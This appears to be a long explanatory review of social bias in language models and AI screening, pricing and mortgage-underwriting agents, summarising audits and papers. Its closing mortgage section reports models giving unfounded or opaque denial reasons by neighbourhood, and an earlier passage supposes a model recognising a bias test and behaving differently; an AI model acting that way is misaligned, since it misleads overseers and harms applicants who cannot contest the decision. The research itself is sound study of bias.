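In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When they asked the model directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and other negative things, agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. They also had it pair "black" and "white" with such words, where an unbiased model would choose "black" about half the time. Stereotypical answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. But when they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model gave stereotypical answers only 38.5% of the time, which is a bias against the White names. Post-training therefore reduced bias in the direct questions, increased it in the colour-word pairings and reversed it in the pairings with names.

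Sun and colleagues think the post-trained model represents an ambiguous "black" as a colour, so its safeguards against racism do not activate. They tested this on a smaller version, Llama 3 8B, by replacing its internal representation of the two words with one from a prompt plainly about race. Stereotypical answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

If the model takes "black" to mean a colour, its word lists partly reflect the English habit of linking darkness with bad things. This changes how to read the earlier results from Bai and colleagues, who found the strongest racial associations in tests with the word "black" and weaker ones in tests with African names. The name tests are the better guide for judging a screening agent, which reads names on résumés more often than it sorts words under "black" and "white".

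Bias against African American English is harder to dismiss as a quirk of vocabulary, and training on human feedback seems to have done little to reduce it. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which did not have this training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the adjectives each model most strongly associated with African Americans and with the dialect, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the models were asked explicitly about African Americans, the average rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. Other differences between the two models may have contributed to the improvement on explicit questions.

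Post-training has reduced other biases more broadly, though unevenly. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training produced completions that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

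Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and post-training can also affect the answer through this reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026) ran Bai and colleagues' word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without the reasoning step, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

| Model | Average bias score without reasoning | With reasoning |
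|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The Claude Opus 4.1 results are better evidence of reasoning's effect, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

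They then repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups, such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but tends to appear near words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any of the models. This suggests that the associations remain in place and that reasoning helps some models apply what post-training taught them about prejudice. Apsel and Jones offer this only as a possible explanation, since the companies do not disclose enough about their training to check it. They also warn that a model might learn to score well on such tests and still be biased elsewhere.

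### Separating pretraining from later tuning

Comparing a model before and after post-training shows what changed, but not how much of the final pattern of bias was already there. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The models had different pretraining, and their developers had tuned them on different collections of instructions with example answers. The researchers tuned each model on each collection three times, with different random settings, and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Most were cognitive biases such as framing, where a treatment with a "90% survival rate" looks better than one with a "10% mortality rate".

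Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same data, so pretraining explains more of the variation in bias than tuning does. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are more like each other than like outsiders. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Even the highest score is low, so pretraining still leaves a lot of the variation unexplained.

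Pretraining and tuning can combine to produce belief bias, a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure, both models scored close to zero before tuning, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, most versions of each model kept the same direction of bias. Tuning therefore made the bias appear, but pretraining had largely determined its direction.

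OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text, so "pretraining" in this experiment covers all three differences. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that others had tuned, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to OLMo and T5. All four models are small and old by current standards.

The experiment is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found. Both tuning collections were general and taught the models to follow instructions, whereas Llama 3's post-training also aimed to stop it from endorsing prejudice. General tuning may leave inherited biases largely unchanged, even though training aimed at a particular bias can reverse it.

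### Bias in text that models write

Developers increasingly train language models on text written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. Human bias can then reach a new model without any new human text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They fine-tuned the model on 3,600 professional biographies, varying the share it had written itself from none to half.

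When the training data included generated biographies, the model became better at recognising a man's profession from his biography and worse at recognising a woman's. It suggested higher salaries for both, but the increase was larger for men, so the gap widened. After the model had trained on its own output for several rounds, its bias grew and its performance eventually fell for the majority group too.

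Most of the generated biographies were biased because the researchers had asked for bias, so the experiment shows that bias can spread this way but not how much would spread in ordinary use. The largest disparities in hiring recommendations, however, came from a condition closer to ordinary use, in which the biographies were written with a neutral prompt that gave no gender cues and did not ask for equal numbers of men and women. A developer might also miss the problem, because in a parallel experiment on cultural bias, modest amounts of generated text improved performance on tasks that had little to do with bias but worsened it on tasks such as detecting misogyny.

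Some traits may pass between models through generated text that never mentions them, so deleting biased sentences may not remove every bias. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model, told to be obsessed with cats, continued number sequences. A "student" model trained on these numbers sometimes showed a fondness for cats too, although the training data did not mention cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

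According to the 2026 paper, the effect comes from LoRA, a tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If this is right, the risk is lower for developers who train all of a model's weights. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its tuning service. A fondness for cats also differs greatly from a prejudice against a group of applicants, so subliminal learning is for now a possible but undemonstrated route for inherited bias.

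### Tracing a decision back to its source

Few studies trace a model's bias to particular documents. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for doing this with word embeddings, but embeddings do not make decisions. The most direct test for a language model would be to pretrain it again without the suspect documents and see whether its decision changes. Itzhak and colleagues considered a simpler version, pretraining the same model on different collections of text, but rejected it as too expensive.

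The link between web text and a biased hiring decision is therefore mostly an inference. Hofmann and colleagues note that the web pages used for pretraining include parodies of African American English, and that the strength of the prejudice varied with the text a model had learned from. Pretraining text is thus a likely source, but they did not trace any of the models' judgments to a particular parody. Bai and colleagues also offer only hypotheses about the causes of the associations they measured. The evidence from generated biographies is firmer because the researchers controlled the training data and could compare models that had received different amounts of it. However, that evidence concerns a late stage of training and a few thousand documents rather than billions.

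Some biased decisions may have no source in the training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025) that models can form new biases as they try out options and respond to the results. For example, an agent that assigns work might happen to try someone from one group first, get a good result and keep choosing people from that group. It would then learn nothing about other groups, like the employer in the earlier example who never interviewed applicants from the south. Cleaning the training data would not prevent this, because the bias would come from the agent's own short history of decisions.

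## Do AI agents that screen job and rental applicants treat groups differently?

When screening résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, most language models released since 2024 treat Black and White applicants about equally or slightly favour Black applicants. Most also tend to favour women. Large American employers, by contrast, slightly favour White applicants and on average treat men and women alike. Some audits contradict these findings, and there is far less evidence about age, disability and rental applications.

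### The human baseline

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment on a much larger scale. Between 2019 and 2021 they sent about 84,000 invented applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or about 9%.

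Companies differed a great deal. The 20% of companies with the largest race gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the same three economists graded 97 of the companies. The five with the worst grade contacted White applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade contacted both groups at nearly the same rate. Men and women were equally likely to be contacted overall, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

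Differences in how companies screen applicants give people some protection, because someone turned away by a biased company can apply to a fairer one. If many employers screened with the same model, an applicant would face the same bias at all of them.

### The same test with language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested how language models screen job applicants. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. They gave a model one applicant at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The model always gave its most likely answer, without writing out any reasoning first. A second test compared men and women in 48,048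 pairs.

In the table, a positive race gap favours White names and a positive gender gap favours men. Both gaps are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap that stays statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

| Model | Released | Share advanced in race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
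| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
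| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names and the only one that clearly favoured men. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast also favoured Black names, but by margins that could be due to chance given the number of models tested. The other four showed no measurable gap. Nine of the 12 later models in the gender test clearly favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap of all, advancing about 28% of women and 22% of men.

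GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap of 2.12 points is almost identical to the 2.1 points in the field experiment. Gao and colleagues instead compare the model's gap with a human gap of 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap within employers, and conclude that the model was more biased than people. The 2.1-point figure is the better benchmark because Kline and colleagues sent both applications in each pair to the same job, so it already compares applicants to the same employer.

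The model's racial gap is less similar to the employers' than it looks, because the model advanced 91% of all applicants, whereas employers contacted about 24%. With the model, White applicants therefore got only about 2% more interviews than Black applicants, who got about a quarter more rejections.

Names can affect a model's decisions even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini made different decisions about the two applicants in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. It favored the Black applicant in 904 of those pairs and the White applicant in 871, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of them may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently even at settings meant to prevent this. The rest would mean that some applicants missed out on an interview because of their name, but that this happened about equally often to both races.

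Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that post-training caused the reversal. They propose that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced prejudice from its pretraining text, that post-training then pushed later models past neutral, and that better methods have since brought some of them back.

The comparison also includes only one older model. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Veldanda and others that found no detectable race or gender bias in a few models from that period, but they think the test's résumés differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of race.

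They also report that the models that favour Black names tend to favour women, as one would expect if both preferences had the same cause. But across the 13 models with both results in the table, the correlation is only about 0.3, and it drops to about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap but an ordinary gender gap, while Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gender gap and no measurable race gap.

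### Audits with different results

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drew the work experience, education and skills at random from real distributions, and added names that suggested a race and gender. The model scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with similar White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

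Differences this small can still change who gets hired. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points could mean that six applicants in a hundred lose five points each and the rest lose nothing. An and colleagues estimated the effect if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants. Compared with similar White men, Black men's chances of being accepted would be 1.4 percentage points lower, White women's 1.4 points higher, and Black women's 1.7 points higher.

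Black men scored below White men but Black women scored above White women, so an audit of race alone would have found that Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than White applicants. Gao and colleagues' race gaps are also averages over men and women, and could hide a penalty for Black men in the same way.

The two studies may disagree about GPT-3.5 and gender because they looked at different applicants. When a model accepts 91% of people, a name can change the outcome only for those it rates near the bottom. A cut-off that 35% of applicants pass tests how the model treats much stronger candidates. The studies may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

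The pattern of scores stayed the same when An and colleagues added a real job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. The applicant's location seemed to matter more. The preference for women was stronger, and the penalty for Black men weaker, for applicants from California or New York than for those from Florida, Georgia or Texas. This is weak evidence that the model adjusts to local politics, because the comparison covers only five states.

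The version of the study that An and colleagues published in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than similar White men, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers. This is evidence against a sharp change between 2023 and 2024, because all four added models came out in 2024.

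Other evidence suggests that the preference for women is older than Gao and colleagues' results imply. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from around 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 120 real résumés with the names or pronouns changed. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, although most models suggested paying them less.

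The strongest preference for White names comes from embedding models, a different kind of model that searches for candidates by measuring how close each résumé is to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan tested three of them in 2024. The University of Washington reports that these models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These figures show how often one group came out ahead, not by how much, so they cannot be compared directly with gaps in percentage points. The results matter for agents that search a database before judging the candidates they find, because Gao and colleagues tested only the judging.

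A human reviewer may not correct such a preference. The University of Washington reports a later experiment in which 528 people chose candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. They showed little racial bias without the recommendations, but copied the system's bias when they had them.

Adding a name to a résumé can change the score a model gives it, whichever group the name suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared scores for the same résumés with and without names. A fast Claude model gave a strong finance résumé higher scores when it had a Black, Hispanic or White name, while a fast Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant's résumé lower scores with names from any of the three groups. A slower ChatGPT model raised an underqualified applicant's score only when the name suggested a Black person. Comparing just one group's résumés with nameless ones could therefore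 make a general effect of names look like bias about that group.

Real applicants reveal their identity through more than a name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) varied the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words in 2,484 résumés. A man might be described as "decisive", for example, and a woman as "empathetic". Five models then recommended jobs for each candidate and explained their judgements. They recommended only slightly more management jobs to men. They used more words about warmth and fewer about agency for women, but mostly because they repeated the descriptions in the résumés. Even a model that treats names alike can therefore repeat stereotypes that applicants or their referees wrote into the application.

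*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B on résumés written for 14 jobs in India. The résumés carried surnames either from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection against discrimination, or from other groups. The paper found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting, and a parallel study with American surnames also found little or no bias. Scores for a single résumé could still differ sharply between surnames. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened IT résumé a score of 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy, though other examples favoured the protected group.

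The order of the résumés mattered much more than the names. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues cite a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which order effects were also comparable in size to the differences between groups. Order effects mainly reduce accuracy, but they could harm particular groups if an agent listed applicants in an order related to their background, such as alphabetically by surname.

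### Inherited prejudice, overcorrection or near-neutrality?

These results support three different accounts of what models do with human prejudice.

One possible explanation is that the models still carry inherited bias, and that developers have removed it only where it is easiest to see. Auditors have used first names to test for bias for twenty years, so a developer who wants to avoid scandal will check names first. Less obvious signals may still trigger bias, as African American English did in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments. The penalty for Black men in most of the models that An and colleagues tested also fits this explanation, because a developer who checked race and gender separately would miss it. But all of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier.

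Overcorrection explains the gaps in favour of Black names and women better than inherited bias does. The large employers in the field experiment favoured White names and had no average preference between men and women, so a model that copied decisions like theirs would show neither gap. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they too suspect post-training as the cause. Karvonen and Marks, whom Keita and colleagues cite, found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates after adding realistic details to their prompts.

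Evidence from outside hiring is mixed. Post-training made Llama 3 70B less likely to endorse openly prejudiced statements, but Sun and colleagues found that it also strengthened the model's stereotypical associations with the words "black" and "white". None of these hiring audits compared a model before and after post-training, so other causes remain possible. For example, newer models have probably been trained on more text about the famous résumé experiments, and Gao and colleagues reused names from those experiments. A model that recognised the test might favour the Black applicant for that reason, and behave differently with an ordinary application.

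The argument that AI screening is nearly neutral is based on how small the gaps are. In 12 of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested, the race gap was smaller than the 2.1-point gap among employers. GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable gap for race or gender, and Roy and colleagues found none for caste in four other recent models. An employer that replaced an average human screener with one of these models would probably reduce unequal treatment based on applicants' names.

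However, newer models are not always neutral. Three of the four models from 2026 in Gao and colleagues' audit still clearly favoured Black names, by 0.67 to 1.60 points. The audit also had the models judge one applicant at a time, the format in which Bai and colleagues found GPT-4 less biased. Models from the same year differ so much that an employer has to test the one it uses, on its own kind of applicants and in the format its agent will use.

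### Age and disability

Name tests cover neither age nor disability, although human employers discriminate on both. Keita and colleagues cite a review by Lippens and others of nearly all the résumé experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that employers discriminated against disabled, older and less attractive applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. Kline and colleagues found less age discrimination at large American companies. Applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely than younger ones to hear from an employer, a difference less than a third the size of the race gap.

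The main AI result on disability in this literature concerns GPT-4, a model from 2023. Keita and colleagues report that when Glazko and others added disability-related awards to a résumé, GPT-4 ranked it lower. Awards normally help a candidate, so the drop suggests that the model reacted to the disability rather than the achievement. The result shows how an agent could infer a disability from a scholarship, a club or a volunteer post, even when the application form never asks about it, though a single study of an old model cannot show how current agents behave.

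Age is harder to test with paired résumés than traits signaled by a name, because a 55-year-old and a 25-year-old cannot have identical careers. If the older applicant has more experience, that difference may matter to the job. If both have the same short work history, decades of the older applicant's life are unaccounted for. Kline and colleagues gave applicants of all ages two or three previous jobs, so the age penalty they found may partly reflect those missing years.

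Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both applicants in each pair the same age, so their results for 14 models provide no evidence about age bias. They also report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against older workers, Black applicants and women. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

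### Tenant scores

The best-known evidence on rental applicants comes from *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a lawsuit filed in federal court in Massachusetts in 2022. SafeRent sells American landlords a score meant to predict how well an applicant will keep to a lease. Two Black women who used housing vouchers sued the company after landlords turned them down. Their complaint alleged that the score counted eviction records and credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, but ignored the vouchers.

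When a tenant has a voucher, a public housing agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord, so the landlord loses less if the tenant stops paying. A score that ignores the voucher treats tenants with and without one as equal risks. Suppose the rent is $1,500 a month and the voucher covers $1,100 of it. A tenant who misses three months of payments would cost the landlord $1,200 with the voucher and $4,500 without it.

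According to the complaint, the score put voucher holders at a disadvantage, especially Black and Hispanic applicants, because those applicants have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to use vouchers. This is a disparate impact claim, with credit history as a proxy for race. An audit that changed only the applicant's name would probably have missed the alleged effect.

The court approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop giving landlords scores for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score. The company did not admit wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the score had the effect the tenants alleged.

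## Do AI agents charge or offer different groups different prices?

In tests, language models have denied mortgages more often to applicants from minority neighbourhoods than to otherwise identical applicants from White ones, and have suggested lower salaries for women than for men with the same work record. The gaps vary widely between models, and most of the mortgage evidence comes from small or older models. Sellers of tutoring, rides and car insurance have also charged more in places where more minority customers live, but that evidence predates today's AI agents. This section counts salaries as prices because employers pay them for work, and includes loan approvals because a refusal can cost a borrower more than a high interest rate.

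### How a price can differ when nobody enters the group

A seller that prices each customer separately usually estimates how much the customer will cost to serve and how much they are willing to pay. For a lender, the main cost is the risk that the borrower won't repay, and for an insurer it is the expected claims. A shop's costs are nearly the same for every customer, so its individual prices depend almost entirely on willingness to pay.

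Both estimates can vary by group even if the seller's records never mention group membership. Discrimination in hiring can leave a group with lower and less steady incomes, which makes its members more likely to miss payments. An accurate model will then charge them more. A biased label or missing outcomes can also cause a model to overestimate their risk and overcharge them.

Willingness to pay is harder to judge. Some people accept high prices because they are rich, and others because they have nowhere else to go. A borrower with one bank nearby may accept a rate that a borrower with three offers would refuse. Whatever the reason, a pricing agent can learn to charge more in certain postcodes from sales records in which customers there kept accepting higher prices. This kind of pricing can hurt a group without any inherited bias, because the pattern can appear in the records even if nobody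 in them was prejudiced.

### Equal prices for people who cost the same

Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, set out a condition that separates the two estimates. Among people who cost the same to serve, both groups must face the same distribution of prices. In symbols, for every cost c and every set of prices M:

P(price is in M | cost c, group A) = P(price is in M | cost c, group B)

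Two people with the same cost may still get different prices, as long as the high prices don't fall more often on one group.

A pricing rule that ignores group membership can easily break this condition. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B want the same loan, and lending to either group costs the lender an average of $500 per loan. As in the earlier examples, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of the city. Northerners have several lenders nearby and won't pay more than $600, while southerners have few and will pay up to $800. The lender knows only each applicant's neighbourhood, and charges northerners $600 and southerners $800.

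| | Offered $600 | Offered $800 | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | $640 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | $760 |

Group B pays $120 more on average for a loan that costs the lender the same.

If southerners really cost the lender $700, the same offers would satisfy the condition. Every borrower would pay $100 above cost, and group B would still pay $120 more on average. The condition therefore permits large differences between groups when they reflect cost. It also depends on true cost, which nobody observes in advance. A lender that wrongly believed southerners cost $700 would think its prices were fair, although they broke the condition.

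Complying can lead some people to turn down loans without lowering the price for others. Suppose every borrower costs the lender $500 and the lender still knows only each person's neighbourhood. It then has to make the north and the south the same offers. Its most profitable single price is $800, which every northerner refuses, including 80 people from group A. If the lender also knows each person's group, it can earn more by offering $600 to 20 northerners from each group and $800 to everyone else. The other 60 northerners in group A still turn the loan down. In both cases, the southerners in group B still pay $800.

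This example is deliberately harsh, because the lender has no competitor willing to undercut it. Strack and Yang also study a seller without competitors, and show that either group may benefit from the condition while some customers with a low willingness to pay get priced out. They then consider a stricter rule, which also requires the prices people actually pay and the share who buy to match across groups. This rule helps the group with the higher willingness to pay and harms the other. People may be willing to pay more because they are rich or because they lack alternatives, so the rule could help or harm the disadvantaged group.

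### Mortgages before language models

Records of American mortgage lending are unusually good because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires many lenders to report their applications and decisions. In 2023, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. These raw rates don't account for differences in risk between applicants.

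Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, came closer to comparing similar applicants. They used 4.1 million applications for standard home loans from 2018 and 2019, with each applicant's credit score, debt payments relative to income, and loan size relative to home value. The table shows gaps relative to non-Hispanic White applicants, with denial gaps in percentage points and interest rate gaps in hundredths of a percentage point.

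| What the comparison holds equal | Black, denials | Black, interest | Hispanic, denials | Hispanic, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.4 | 17.8 | 4.6 | 21.2 |
| Credit score, debts and loan-to-value ratio | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 9.6 |
| The same, and the lender | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Accounting for these measures of risk removes most of the raw gaps. A denial gap of 2.7 points is still large compared with the 5.3% denial rate for White applicants. For Hispanic borrowers, the risk measures remove just over half of the interest gap. Comparing borrowers at the same lender removes most of the rest, which suggests that Hispanic borrowers more often use expensive lenders. They could therefore pay more overall even if each lender treated its own customers alike.

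Researchers disagree about what explains the remaining denial gap. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev calculate that a missing factor could not fully explain it, even if that factor were as closely tied to race and to lenders' decisions as the credit score is. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential data that included recommendations from race-blind underwriting software. They found a remaining gap of one to two percentage points, and evidence that risk factors missing from their data explain at least part of it. They conclude that unequal treatment plays a smaller role than earlier research suggested. The software recommended approving minority applicants less often because they tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the home.

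For interest rates, the American mortgage market allows a more direct test of the condition. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee lenders against borrowers' defaults. As NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* explains, they charge a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. Two borrowers with the same score and ratio therefore have the same credit cost for the lender, so a higher rate for one of them cannot be payment for extra default risk.

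Using this approach, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly higher rates than White borrowers with equal risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year, a figure that also covers loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Part of the gap may reflect borrowers' choices about whether to pay an upfront fee, called discount points, for a lower interest rate. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev cite studies that disagree about how much of the gap this explains.

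Automation did not remove these price gaps. For mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, Bartlett and colleagues found that the gaps were similar at financial-technology lenders and other lenders. For some FHA loans, the gaps were smaller at the technology lenders. An algorithm with no data on race could produce such gaps by charging more to people who seldom compare offers, though the interest rates alone are not enough to establish that this happened.

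Discounts can cause the same problem when staff decide who gets one. Strack and Yang mention that America's consumer finance regulator investigated the bank Wells Fargo over "statistically significant disparities" in the discounts it gave women and Black applicants. The discounts cut interest rates by a quarter to three quarters of a percentage point, so the smallest would save about $750 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. An agent allowed to offer discounts would need the same scrutiny as the staff it replaced.

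Better prediction can also widen gaps between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared a traditional statistical model of default with machine-learning models, using about ten million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. Switching to machine learning made about 65% of White and Asian borrowers look less risky, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to the researchers' summary of the paper.

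Fuster and colleagues found that most of the change came from the newer models' flexibility, meaning their ability to fit complicated patterns, and little from the models working out borrowers' race from other features. A flexible model can learn, for example, that a small deposit matters far more when the credit score is low. If one group has more borrowers with that combination, its estimated risk rises even if the model learns nothing about race. The researchers also expected machine learning to allow some people in disadvantaged groups to get mortgages they otherwise couldn't. A lender could therefore approve more Black applicants and still charge them higher rates than White applicants.

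### Language models as mortgage underwriters

The models in those studies learned from repayment records. A language model also learns associations from its training text. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports an early test in which researchers at Lehigh University gave commercial language models mortgage applications that were identical except for race. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. The prompts stated each applicant's race, which a lender's real prompt is unlikely to do.

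Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, left out the applicant's race and varied the neighbourhood. They took real 2023 loan applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents in five states, and matched each one with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. This produced 8,373 pairs. They then asked each model to approve or deny each application twice, once with each neighbourhood's details, while keeping the applicant's income, debts, loan and loan-to-value ratio the same.

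The four models were small, with seven or eight billion weights each. Three were general-purpose models from 2024, and the fourth was a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for finance. The researchers compared denials separately for 15 combinations of state and minority group. A positive gap means more denials for the minority neighbourhood.

| Model | Average denial gap, points | Combinations with a significant gap |
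|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 of 15 |

The largest gap in denial rates was 20.6 percentage points. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34.0% of the same applications when it was White. Gaps were generally smaller for Asian neighbourhoods than for Black and Hispanic ones.

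Mistral-7B made nearly the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons. The models had to choose from the nine standard reasons that American lenders report. When Mistral-7B denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for that neighbourhood and 2.56 for the White one. It chose "other" in 51.3% of the denials for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% of those for the White one. Applicants who learn that their debts are too high can pay some off before applying again, but they can't correct or dispute a reason listed as "other".

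Some of the models' reasons for denying loans had no basis in the application. Llama-3.1-8B cited the collateral (the home that secures the loan) in 39.7% of denials for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 25.4% for the matched White ones, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. The prompt contained no credit history, but the finance model cited it in 52.6% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for White ones.

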